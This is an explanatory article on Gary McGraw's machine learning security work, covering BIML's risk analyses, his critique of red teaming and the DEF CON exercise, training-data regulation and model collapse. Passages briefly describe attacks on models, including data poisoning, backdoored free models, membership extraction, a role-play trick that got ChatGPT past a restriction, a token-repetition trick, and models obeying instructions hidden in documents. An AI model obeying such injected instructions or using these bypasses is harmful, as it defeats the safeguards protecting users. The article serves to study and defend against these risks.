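# Gary McGraw's talks, columns and interviews on machine learning security since 2019

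## Who Gary McGraw is and the ideas he brought from software security

Gary McGraw is a computer scientist and author who helped found software security, the part of computer security that deals with building programs so that attackers have less to exploit. Since 2019 he has applied its ideas to machine learning, in which a system learns a task from examples. He does this in keynotes, magazine columns, interviews and podcasts, mostly on behalf of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small nonprofit research group in Virginia that he co-founded in January 2019. His central claim is that developers have to design security into machine learning systems, because attacking the finished product and patching whatever breaks will not make it secure.

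### From neural networks to software security

McGraw came to AI through philosophy. In *Q&A*, he told Samarrai (2017) that an undergraduate course at the University of Virginia led him to Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who studies analogy and perception with computer models. After watching one of these models run, McGraw decided to do his doctorate with Hofstadter at Indiana University.

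There he worked on neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. According to *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), his first publication, in 1989, was on a recurrent network, which feeds its own output back in and so can handle sequences. His CV (McGraw, 2026) lists a technical report on recurrent networks with Robert Montante and David Chalmers under April 1990, so the work probably dates from 1989 and the report from the following spring. His 1995 doctorate, in computer science and cognitive science, was on Letter Spirit, a program that looks at a few letters drawn on a grid, works out their style and designs the rest of the alphabet to match. McGraw had therefore done AI research before 2019, though not for more than twenty years.

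In 1995 McGraw joined Reliable Software Technologies, a Virginia company later renamed Cigital. He says he knew nothing about security when he arrived. His first task was a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to automatically find buffer overflows, which happen when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than the memory can hold. That work led to static analysis, in which a tool checks source code for mistakes without running it, and then to a commercial product, Fortify.

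The books began with *Java Security* (1996), which McGraw wrote with Edward Felten about the programming language Java. McGraw then wondered how engineers as good as Java's had got security wrong, and where less gifted engineers could learn to do better. He told Farrow that there was nowhere to learn this. He and John Viega wrote *Building Secure Software* (2001) to fill the gap, and *Software Security* (2006) set out the method he still uses.

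Cigital grew to about 500 people with McGraw as its chief technology officer. Synopsys, a large maker of chip-design software, completed its purchase of the firm on 30 November 2016 for an undisclosed sum (Synopsys, 2016). McGraw stayed on as a vice president until he resigned, in January 2019 according to the *Business* page of his website.

BIML grew out of curiosity about what had changed in machine learning over thirty years. McGraw and a few others started reading current papers and decided, he told Farrow, that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security. His co-founder Harold Figueroa had directed machine intelligence research for intelligence applications, according to Lawfare's *Harold Figueroa*. The group still meets on Fridays to read papers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $150,000 for its early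 research: a taxonomy of known attacks, a study of how networks' representation of information affects risk, and an analysis of design risks in machine learning systems generally.

### The first run of the Silver Bullet podcast

McGraw was also an experienced interviewer, having hosted the monthly *Silver Bullet Security Podcast* from April 2006 to December 2018. Vigna forwarded Cigital's launch announcement to a mailing list for penetration testers (*Silver Bullet Security Podcast with Gary McGraw*, 2006). The format was an in-depth interview with one security expert, and the first was a 20-minute conversation with Avi Rubin, a Johns Hopkins professor known for his work on electronic-voting security. Later guests included the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the journalist Brian Krebs and Howard Schmidt of the White House. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* printed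 excerpts. The podcast's name is a joke about Fred Brooks's essay "No Silver Bullet", which argued that no single technique would transform software engineering.

On the *Silver Bullet Security Podcast* page, McGraw reports an average of more than 13,000 listeners an episode and "many millions" of downloads. That average comes to about two million listens across the whole run, so the download figure is either too high or includes many repeat downloads.

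The same page gives the length of the run as thirteen and a half years, but its own dates, April 2006 to December 2018, span twelve years and nine months. That is 153 months, which matches the 153 episodes listed in the CV. The CV dates the last six episodes to 2019, but this is a typing error, because a version from November 2018 already dated the July to October episodes to 2019 (McGraw, 2018). McGraw revived the podcast in March 2026 with machine learning security as its subject.

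### Bugs, flaws and how to find them

Most of what McGraw says about machine learning depends on the distinction between bugs and flaws, which he brought from software security. A bug is a mistake in code, while a flaw is a mistake in design that correct code will not remove.

Software can be insecure because of a bug in its code or a flaw in its design. A small login service that checks a name and a password could have both. If the programmer reads the name with gets(), a C function that does not check the length of its input, a long enough name will spill into neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use the spill to take over the program. Changing a line or two fixes this bug. But if the design sets no limit on the number or speed of requests, an attacker can still try passwords all night, even though every line of code does what the design asks. Slides for one of McGraw's talks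 use gets() as the example of a bug (Cigital, 2012), and Black Duck, the company that Synopsys's software security group became in 2024, uses a service with no request limits to explain design flaws.

McGraw's favourite example in 2006 was Windows Metafile, an image format from the late 1980s that allowed a picture to contain code that ran while the computer decoded it. Microsoft had included this feature on purpose. Attackers used it to install spyware and other malicious software, on at least a million computers by some estimates. In a March 2006 column for the magazine *IT Architect*, McGraw argued that Microsoft had missed the danger because it spent most of its effort hunting for bugs, and nobody had asked what an attacker might do with a feature that worked as intended.

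In the column, he also estimates that about half of all software security defects are flaws, a figure he has repeated ever since. In support, he cites his many discussions with Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, but gives no count of defects, so the estimate is best taken as the judgement of two experienced people. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that flaws are common and that code review misses them, which the metafile case illustrates.

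Penetration testing means attacking a finished system to find its weaknesses. People usually call the equivalent exercise for AI models red teaming. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and shows how to reach it, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these testers did not get in with the attacks they tried in the time they had. Somebody testing the login service might spend the week on malformed names and never try ten thousand passwords. McGraw has objected to relying on such tests since at least 1997, when he gave a conference paper calling on developers to scrap "penetrate-and-patch".

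McGraw would keep penetration tests. In *Expert Insights*, McGraw (2020) ranks seven "touchpoints", his word for security practices that developers can add to whatever process they already follow. He puts code review first, architectural risk analysis second and penetration testing third. He objects to relying on penetration testing alone and to its timing, since it often happens after the system is finished, when repairs are harder and cost more.

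Architectural risk analysis is his main tool for finding flaws. InformIT's *The Role of Architectural Risk Analysis in Software Security*, a chapter from his 2006 book, lays out the steps. The analysts first read the design documents, mark the system's boundaries, identify sensitive data and agree on who might attack. Then they argue about how the system works, because disagreement among the people who built it often points to a weak spot. They estimate how likely each attack is to succeed against the existing controls and how much it would harm the organisation, rank the risks, and recommend countermeasures. For the login service, they would notice that requests come from strangers, ask what stops a stranger from guessing indefinitely, rate the risk as high and propose a limit on attempts. McGraw advises bringing in specialists from outside the design team, since designers tend to share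 the assumptions that caused the flaw.

The method's results depend on who takes part, a weakness McGraw admits. In a 2023 slide deck on design flaws, he described the usual practice as "bunch of smart guys in a room", with sporadic and inconsistent results. Two competent teams may rank the same risks differently, and a finished list may still be missing some risks.

The Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, describes what companies do about software security. McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess published the first edition in 2009. Its researchers study existing security programmes and record which activities each firm carries out, such as reviewing code with a tool or training developers. In *BSIMM*, McGraw insists that it is a study and "not a 'how to' guide". The ninth edition, the last he worked on, drew on 120 firms. In *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*,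 McGraw, Migues and West call it a "measuring stick" with which a firm can compare its own programme with others. Black Duck now runs the study, and its sixteenth edition covers 128 activities in more than 100 firms. A bank can use BSIMM to see that most of its peers review their designs and it does not. BSIMM does not measure how secure a firm's software is, and a firm could carry out many of the activities badly.

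### HOW and WHAT

McGraw (2023) gives his simplest explanation of how machine learning differs from ordinary software in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, a slide deck of 5 July 2023. An ordinary program is about HOW to do a task, such as finding a triangle by looking for three line segments that intersect. Machine learning is about WHAT the result should be, so the developer supplies several examples of triangles and hopes that the model "solves the problem in a reasonable fashion". Developers use machine learning when they cannot write down the rules for a task. For example, nobody can list the exact rules by which a person recognises a face, but photographs of faces are plentiful.

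McGraw warns in his notes to the slides that models often "cheat". He cites a well-known example in which an image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. An engineer could read every line of the program that trained such a classifier and find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the photographs. This is why McGraw calls data the most important aspect of machine learning security and puts less of the risk in the learning algorithm. The order of his touchpoints also fits machine learning less well. He put code review first partly because nearly every project has code to review, but in machine learning the code explains only part of what the system does.

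The contrast between HOW and WHAT fits the trained model better than it does the whole system. The same slides divide a generic machine learning system into nine components. Some of these, such as the step that converts raw data into a form the algorithm can use, are conventional programs that can have conventional bugs. A company that took the contrast too literally might neglect these programs.

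A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large WHAT machine. It is a neural network that learns from a vast quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a passage, it estimates the probability of each possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The first stage of training needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the next token. In a later stage, people show the model the kind of answer they want. McGraw went further and told Farrow that such models do not understand, reason or think. The mechanism described here does not settle whether prediction on this scale can amount to any of those things.

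A foundation model is a large general model that one company builds and others use as the base for their own applications. McGraw uses "black box" for the parts these users cannot inspect, including the training data and the evaluation. In his contrast between HOW and WHAT, a business that builds on a foundation model hasn't written the HOW or seen the WHAT.

McGraw uses "machine learning security" to mean building security into machine learning technology. Using machine learning to protect something else, such as a network from intruders, is a different subject. He avoids the term "adversarial machine learning" because it implies a clever attacker, and some of the risks he cares about don't need one. For example, a model that learns from confidential records may reveal them in normal use. But the wider term also covers problems that many people would file under fairness or reliability, such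 as discrimination and overconfidence, which the 2023 slides count among the risks. BIML's first list of risks, from 2020, therefore covers more ground than a security department might expect.

### His interests

BIML is a US 501(c)(3) nonprofit, and McGraw describes himself as officially retired. He also advises and invests in security companies, and the list changes often. In March 2024, the biography attached to his interview with Farrow listed him on the advisory boards of Calypso AI, Legit, Irius Risk, Maxmyinterest and Red Sift. The biography in *No Security Meter for AI* (McGraw, 2026), for a talk on 11 November 2026, names Maxmyinterest, which manages cash deposits, along with Starseer and Vaultree, an encryption company. *Business*, on a 2026 version of McGraw's website, lists Legit Security, Red Sift and Protopia AI among his active investments.

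Some of these companies sell AI security products, and McGraw has praised them in public. When he joined CalypsoAI's board in May 2023, the company quoted him as saying it was "leading the world" in technical controls for AI risk (CalypsoAI, 2023). In February 2026 Starseer, which sells tools for inspecting AI models and their behaviour, quoted him arguing against treating a model as a black box and only filtering its inputs and outputs. The 2023 slides on design flaws also recommend the product of Irius Risk, whose technical advisory board he chaired from 2020 to 2024.

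When McGraw says that defenders must look inside the model, he is also describing what Starseer sells, so that claim needs support from people who have no stake in it. None of this makes his arguments wrong, and he was attacking penetrate-and-patch long before any of these companies existed.

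## Arguing for security by design in machine learning, 2019 to 2023

In June 2019, five months after he co-founded BIML, McGraw explained its purpose in The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*. People often treat machine learning algorithms as black boxes, he said, but "they're software", so engineers can take a system apart and ask what could go wrong in each piece. The carelessness he saw reminded him of the software business in the early 1990s. The reporter paraphrases McGraw as calling the effort to secure machine learning "one of the defining cybersecurity struggles of the next decade".

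Treating machine learning as software addresses only part of the problem. In the same interview, McGraw admits that we don't always know why these systems do what they do. A bank's engineers may be able to trace where their data came from and how they prepared it, but still be unable to explain why the trained model rejected a particular applicant. McGraw's argument depends only on their ability to trace the data and its preparation, which resembles ordinary engineering.

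### What a list of attacks leaves out

BIML began by sorting the known attacks into manipulation attacks, which change what a system does, and extraction attacks, which get information out of it.

McGraw's example of extraction is a lender that trains a model on personal financial data to decide who should get a loan. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit those records, so traces of them remain in the model even if the lender locks the files away. An attacker who can only submit applications and read the answers may still learn whether someone was a past customer, because models often give more confident answers about records from their training data than about new ones. McGraw overstated the problem when he told The Parallax that such a system "actually knows all the data" that went into it. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa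 and colleagues (2020) wrote more carefully that some aspects of the data end up in the model.

His second example, about loans, involves no attack, so no catalogue of attacks would include it. A bank trains a model on its existing loans. If its staff used to turn down applicants of one race more often, the model will learn to do the same, and the bank may break the law even though its code works perfectly.

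A catalogue does not show what to do about the leak either. The lender could collect fewer records, hide the model's confidence or choose another kind of model, but each choice has drawbacks. McGraw valued the research on attacks but said it did not address design, meaning "how to fix these systems—or if they're even fixable".

By January 2020 BIML had divided the two kinds of attack into six, according to whether the attacker goes after the training data, the input or the model. For the lender, they would look like this:

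| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant false loan records so that the next model learns the wrong lesson | Recover details of past borrowers from the model's answers |
| Input | Alter an application so that the model misjudges it | Work out an applicant's details from the decision |
| Model | Publish a free model with hidden behaviour, which the lender then adopts | Copy the lender's model by observing its answers |

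McGraw told The Parallax that the attack with the free model was new and that BIML itself had thought of it. But Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had already described the danger of tampered models in a 2017 paper that McGraw cites in his 2023 slides.

### Why he starts with the design

In 2020 McGraw made his case to security professionals in a two-part column for the trade news site Dark Reading. The first part covered ordinary software and his seven touchpoints. The first three are code review, architectural risk analysis and penetration testing. The fourth is risk-based security testing, which checks that security features work and probes the flaws found in the risk analysis. The fifth is writing abuse cases, which describe how the system will behave under attack, just as use cases describe its normal behavior. The sixth is security requirements, which cover how secure the system needs to be,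 who will attack it, and how much the owner can afford to spend. The seventh is security operations, which means watching the system once it is running.

McGraw says he ranks the touchpoints by effectiveness, but he puts code review first because it is the easiest to apply. Being easy to apply does not make it the most effective, especially if, as he believes, half of all security defects are design flaws. He also grants that code-scanning tools work less well on newer, more dynamic programming languages.

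For machine learning, McGraw starts with architectural risk analysis instead. In the second part of the column, he estimates that "60% or more" of the security risk comes from the data used to train, test and run a system. The rest comes from the learning algorithm, the source code and other technical matters. A design analysis begins with the origin of the lender's loan records, which a code review would not cover.

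The column gives no derivation for the 60%, and BIML's list of risks has no percentage to support it. Raw data, dataset assembly, datasets and inputs account for only 33 of the 78 risks, or 42%, and a count gives trivial and serious risks the same weight. The share also depends on what counts as data, and BIML's definition is wide enough to include a model's parameters. At about this time McGraw complained to IEEE, the engineers' professional association, about commercial security people whose theories have no data behind them. "Faith-based security is folly," he said. By that standard his 60% is a guess, but his case for starting with design analysis does not depend on it, because that case holds if a good share of the risk lies anywhere outside the code.

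The column then presents the top five of BIML's 78 risks:

1. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has changed, often very slightly, so that the system misjudges them. In 2019 McGraw's example was a stop sign with tape on it, which a vehicle's model took for a 45 mph speed limit.
2. Data poisoning is tampering with the data from which a system learns. McGraw tells engineers to work out how much of that data an attacker could control.
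3. Online system manipulation affects systems that go on learning while people use them. An attacker can feed such a system misleading input until its behaviour drifts.
4. Transfer learning attacks exploit the habit of adapting a model that somebody else trained. The adapted model may inherit hidden behaviour, and an attacker can use a widely available original to prepare attacks on the private version.
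5. Data confidentiality is the lender's problem, in which private records leave traces in the model.

Adversarial examples head the list even though McGraw thinks that they get too much attention and crowd out the other risks.

### Nine components and 78 risks

McGraw builds his talks around a diagram of a generic machine learning system. For an IEEE audience on 19 February 2021, he drew the system's processes as ovals, its collections of things as rectangles and the flow of information as arrows.

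The diagram has nine components. For the lender, the raw data in the world are the records of past customers. Dataset assembly turns them into a form the algorithm can use, producing datasets for training, validation and testing. The learning algorithm produces a model, and evaluation checks how well it does. Once the lender starts using the system, the inputs are new applications, the inference algorithm runs the trained model on them, and the outputs are approvals and refusals. McGraw takes the components one at a time, then adds ten risks that apply to the whole system, such as staff trusting its answers too much.

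Raw data has 13 risks, more than any other component. The slides show two of them, confidentiality and trustworthiness. For trustworthiness, the lender would ask who could tamper with the records and what would happen if a supplier changed them or stopped sending them. The other eleven are in BIML's report. A customer may have a legal right to make the lender delete a record, for example, but traces of it stay in the model unless the lender retrains it. A model may also learn from the wrong part of the data, and sort photographs of cats and dogs by the camera settings stored with them. Or a system's output may end up in its own training data. McGraw and colleagues say this happened to Google Translate, though they call it a rumour on one page and state it as fact on the next.

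The report is better at finding risks than at reducing them. Some of its advice on raw data is practical, such as keeping datasets under version control and checking them for outliers. But one item reads "Protect your data sources if you can", and nothing on the list deals with the customer's right to deletion. McGraw accepted that the work was mainly about naming risks, which he called "more than half the battle" in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*. That may be true of a risk with an obvious remedy, but it is less convincing for a record that nobody can easily remove from a model.

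Within weeks, Adam Shostack, an outside specialist in threat modeling, reviewed the report in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step but found its list of risks hard to use. The list separates confidentiality from storage, for example, although insecure storage is one way to lose confidentiality. It also mixes attackers' actions with things that go wrong and their consequences. He concluded that BIML had produced an analysis but not yet a tool for doing one, and he suggested testing the document on the engineers it was meant for. His criticism also weakens any argument based on the count of 78 risks, because merging the overlapping entries would shorten the list.

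McGraw presented the list in talks and interviews over the next three years. Paul Roberts's podcast, The Security Ledger's *Episode 180*, introduced the top ten to listeners in 2020, soon after the report came out. In January 2021 he discussed BIML and its risks again on Lessons from the School of Security Hard Knocks' *Dr. Gary McGraw*. Later that year Decipher's *Gary McGraw* covered machine learning together with attacks on software suppliers, a sensible combination because many developers build on models they did not train. In a seminar at Purdue University on 26 May 2021, McGraw said that most earlier researchers had studied attacks on running systems or the security of day-to-day operations, while BIML studied the design.

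By 2023 McGraw's message had changed little, but he was directing more of it at managers. His keynote on 12 June was to cover the top five of 78 risks, according to the abstract in SecAppDev's *Gary McGraw* (2023). Three weeks later he added notes to his slides with questions for managers about four of the five, such as whether the data science department ever considers bad actors. The five risks were the same as in 2020, although ChatGPT had been public for more than seven months. He did discuss chatbots that July in Synopsys' *Building Security In Podcast* (2023), which ran from ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, to ChatGPT and covered the danger of believing that such systems understand. The older list also included a system-wide risk that applies to language models, which is that a system may confuse data with commands. This happens when a language model obeys instructions hidden in a document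 it was supposed to summarise.

### Whether testing can make a system secure

The second Dark Reading column opens in the 1990s, when hackers exposed one bug after another, the press covered each breathlessly, and fixing them looked like progress. McGraw had opposed this "penetrate and patch" routine since that decade. People took years to accept that the underlying problem was badly built software, and he thought machine learning research was repeating the cycle with its "attack of the day".

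With White House support, more than 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, spent two and a half days in August 2023 trying to make eight large language models misbehave. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023), McGraw said it was tempting to pretend that developers could sprinkle "magic security dust" on finished systems or "patch them into submission". Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, made the same comparison with the past, saying, "This is computer security 30 years ago."

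McGraw was ruder in his March 2024 interview with Farrow. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he said, and he asked who the "idiots in the executive branch" were. He also accused NIST, the US standards agency, of believing that a new system is secure if the known attacks fail against it. He did not name a document in which NIST takes this position.

His objection is logically sound, because testers learn only about the attacks they try. Random testing does not solve this problem. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such requests would fail. But attackers do not choose their requests at random, and they may need only one failure.

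Flaws are also harder to repair in AI models than in ordinary software, according to a Microsoft team that tests the company's AI products by attacking them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that testers can usually reproduce and explain a traditional vulnerability. When a model produces something harmful, they may not know how often it will do so, why it did, or what other requests would have the same effect, so blocking only the request that caused the harmful output may fix very little.

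McGraw's description of the DEF CON exercise is less fair. AI Village (2023), one of the three groups that ran it, said it aimed to address the models' harms and to train more people to find them. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury likewise say in the abstract of their conference talk, *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, that they built the event to enlarge the community that can evaluate language models. The organizers did not promise in either statement that a weekend of hacking would make the models secure. Companies had their own reason to take part. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, one of the firms that supplied models, told CyberScoop (*Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*) that a company cannot test on that scale with its own staff.

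The White House's account was also more modest than McGraw implies, though it was hasty. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for its science office on 29 August, Mislove (2023) said the event had shown that outside testing was an effective way to identify risks. He called for continuous testing and said the companies would get the data to improve their models. The organisers were still analysing the results when he declared the method effective.

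According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), 2,244 participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. One result fits McGraw's long-held view that some risks need no attacker. Ordinary users can accidentally lead a model to a false answer by letting it know what they hope to hear. The data had serious limits. They did not record which company's model had produced which answer, and some of the models had little safety training while others had extra layers of protection. The judges also sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was a failure, for example when a model rated doctors as more valuable than people in other jobs.

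The organisers tightened the rules for the 2024 exercise. According to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, a flaw now had to be a significant departure from the model's published description, and participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to cause it. Stricter rules make reported flaws more believable, but they do not address flaws that nobody reports. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, came close to McGraw's view after the event when he wrote that red teaming does not account for "unknown unknowns", according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). Governments around the world were then urging AI companies to rely on red teaming.

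The best evidence for the other side is Microsoft's experience with testing. By October 2024 its team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In one operation, the testers found that a video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, and that a malicious file could give an attacker access to the company's internal resources. The service's developers patched the flaw by updating FFmpeg and also moved the program into an isolated environment. That move changed the service's design, so attacking a finished product led to the kind of repair McGraw wants.

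Bullwinkel and colleagues also think that testing is not enough. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive, and they write that the work of securing AI "will never be complete". They also advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, which means designing systems to limit the damage a bad output can do. They hope that layered defences and "secure-first design" will eventually bring attacks on language models under control, as these methods largely did with buffer overflows.

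McGraw ranks penetration testing third among the seven touchpoints, and he wrote in 2020 that good security needs both attack and defence. His later insults obscure how much he and the testers agree on. Neither design analysis nor testing can prove that a system is secure, and BIML says that following its principles guarantees nothing. To show that design analysis deserves most of the effort, McGraw would need to compare what the two methods find in the same machine learning system. His columns and talks from these years contain no such comparison, and neither do Microsoft's five case studies.

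## Large language models, closed training data and regulation, late 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 McGraw previewed a new talk in Oslo at NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The talk covered the ten worst risks of large language models, whereas three months earlier he had still been presenting the top five from 2020. It became "10, 23, 81" and dealt with the fact that most companies now build on a model whose design they cannot examine, a problem his earlier method could not solve.

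### The talk and its three numbers

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, which BIML published on 24 January 2024, adapts the 2020 list of 78 risks to language models and identifies 81. BIML considers ten of these the most important. Twenty-three of the 81 are inside the black box, where only the company that built the model can control them. In *Socks, Crocs, and AI Security*, Atkinson and Harper credit McGraw with 78 risks and place the 23 among them, although the 23 belong to the 2024 list.

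Recursive pollution, in which wrong output from one model ends up in the training data of another, heads the 2024 top ten. Second is data debt, which builds up when a company trains on more text than anyone can check and so takes in whatever rubbish the text contains. Further down are improper use, such as using a word predictor to practise medicine, and prompt manipulation, which means wording prompts to get around a model's restrictions. In his piece with Farrow, McGraw said that ChatGPT would not talk like a pirate until he asked it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot. Neither of the top two risks needs an attacker, whereas an attack headed the 2020 list. This fits McGraw's long-standing view that most of the trouble comes from data.

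McGraw lists in *Talks* where he presented this material. He gave a preview at a philosophy of mind workshop in Rio de Janeiro in January 2024, and in February he spoke to workshops at NDSS, a security research conference in San Diego. His NDSS abstract describes the 23 black box risks as "screaming out for regulation". He gave the talk at Indiana University and in three Scandinavian cities in April, and to Google's engineers in May. He was still giving it in September 2025, at the University of São Paulo.

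That month he also gave a keynote in the round, "Why Machine Learning Security Affects Everyone", at Mind the Sec, a São Paulo trade show with 16,000 attendees. In 2024 his main example of harm to the general public had been elections. He told Ajao, in *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, that people could use language models to produce false information about that year's vote, and that "we need some way of controlling the output". His main proposal does not address this harm well, because a model with a perfectly documented training set could still write false election stories.

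### What the vendor keeps closed

Four of the nine components in McGraw's diagram of a machine learning system lie inside the black box: dataset assembly, the datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. If a lender stops training its own model and builds a loan adviser on a foundation model, its engineers can't find out who collected the data, what they threw out or how they decided that the model was good enough, because the vendor keeps that information to itself. McGraw told Decipher that the customer has to "go along with whatever risk decisions they made".

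The diagram understates how much vendors hide. It leaves the trained model and the inference algorithm outside the box, but a lender that rents a closed model over the internet cannot inspect those either. A lender that downloads an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, gets the trained network but usually not the training data. McGraw told Ajao that all models carry the risks, whether open or closed, large or small. The risks are harder to see in some models than in others. In a 2024 article, he and two co-authors praised OLMo, a project that has released its data and tools as well as its models. Vendors that withhold these things therefore do so by choice, and a regulator could ask them to disclose them.

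Many companies adapt a foundation model by training it further on their own material. McGraw says this does not remove the risks and "all they do is hide them even further". It is plausible that the risks remain, because extra training adjusts connections the network has already learned, usually with far fewer examples. A falsehood may therefore disappear from the answers the company tests but survive elsewhere. McGraw told Farrow that entering the word "poem" a thousand times could make a chatbot behave like a raw text predictor again, so the later training had covered the earlier behaviour without erasing it. This one example does not show that further training never removes anything.

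Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the AI security company Protect AI, told Dark Reading in *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) that attackers had much easier options than attacking the model, such as finding a company's engineers on LinkedIn and tricking them by posing as someone else. This is a fair point about theft, but it doesn't address the risk to a lender whose model has learned something false.

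### A food label for models

McGraw's remedy is regulation, which he admitted to Farrow was an odd position for him. He wants vendors to disclose how they fine-tuned a model and what went into it, much as a food company lists ingredients on a can. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, he demanded a list of "exactly what crap it was that you ate". With that list, a buyer could object to particular sources. His examples are Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts.

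McGraw wants regulation to apply to vendors. BIML's report calls it "folly" to control how people use language models without controlling how the models are designed. BIML's press release, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), is milder and recommends regulating foundation models first and their uses afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act now requires part of what he asked for. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required companies releasing new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped material, normally the top 10%. It also covers licensed data, user data and synthetic data generated by models. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that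 were already on the market. They must also tell businesses that build on their models where the training data came from and how it was selected, though many open-source models are exempt from this second requirement.

A buyer can therefore learn whether a new model took in a lot of Reddit, but not which posts, and a small, vile site may fall below the 10% threshold. McGraw's full list would supply this missing information, but the buyer still wouldn't know what the model had learned from each site. McGraw accepted this when Farrow asked about labelling data sources, saying labels would give "some idea about what the machine became" but would not explain how it works.

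When a fault turns up in ordinary software, a careful company can rebuild the old version with the old tools and look for the cause. In the 2024 article, McGraw and his co-authors ask that vendors be able to do the same with training data, which would be more useful than a label. A lender whose adviser gave a strange answer could then ask the vendor to trace it. A published list of domains would not make that possible.

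### Guitar feedback and lost tails

Recursive pollution, as McGraw explains it, happens when a model generates something false, somebody puts it on the web, and the next model learns it. He compares this to a guitarist standing too close to the amplifier, so that the guitar picks up its own sound and the noise builds into a howl. He told Farrow that "it's happening fast" and that "the math is bad."

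McGraw also uses a bell curve to explain the risk of training on model output. He told Decipher that such training cuts off the curve's tails and fattens its middle, so unusual material disappears, including the points on which medical experts disagree. This problem differs from feedback, which amplifies an error, because the tails can vanish even if every sentence in the training data is true.

For example, a statistician might take the heights of 100 people from a population with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The statistician fits a normal curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those heights most probable, then draws 100 new heights from the curve, throws the old ones away and fits again.

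Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own average. The sample always lies a little closer to that average than to the true one, so the method underestimates the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With *n* samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 99% here. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value. A curve with that variance has a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If its average is still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm has fallen from one in 44 to about one in 2,000.

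Correcting the variance estimate does not prevent this. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) divide by 99 instead of the 100 used in maximum likelihood, which keeps the expected variance constant. The variance in every run still eventually shrinks towards zero because the random errors multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. The average over many runs stays constant only because the variance grows enormously in a few of them.

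The same paper also shows that the process can be slow. The standard deviation takes roughly as many rounds to vanish as there are samples in each round, so with a million samples it would take about a million rounds. A word's survival depends on how often it occurred in the original text. By the paper's formula, a word that appeared 1,000 times will almost certainly survive 100 rounds, while a word that appeared once has about a 2% chance. McGraw is right that rare things disappear first, but "fast" is the wrong description of the process in these simple cases.

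Real language models may do worse than these idealised curves. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small Meta model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that and repeated the process. Later generations got worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

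Their results support both of McGraw's images. Later generations produced more of the text that the original model would have given a high probability, the fat middle of his curve. They also produced strange text that the original model would never have produced, so errors were building up. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

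Developers can keep their old data when they train on model output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive generations of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic text still got worse.

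They also proved the result for a simple linear model. With replacement, the error grows by about the same amount in every round. With accumulation, the data from round *i* make up one part in *i* of the total, and the error they add shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*². Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, the error stays within about 1.64 times its starting value, however many rounds follow. In the image experiments, however, a model that generated faces still got slowly worse under accumulation and stopped producing details such as glasses.

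Later work suggests that total model collapse is unlikely for now, but slower damage is harder to dismiss. *Position* (2025) notes that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several things, and calculates from a simple model that total collapse "poses virtually no present threat". *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves a model worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), languages with little online text may suffer earlier and more severely because they are already in the tails of the data distribution.

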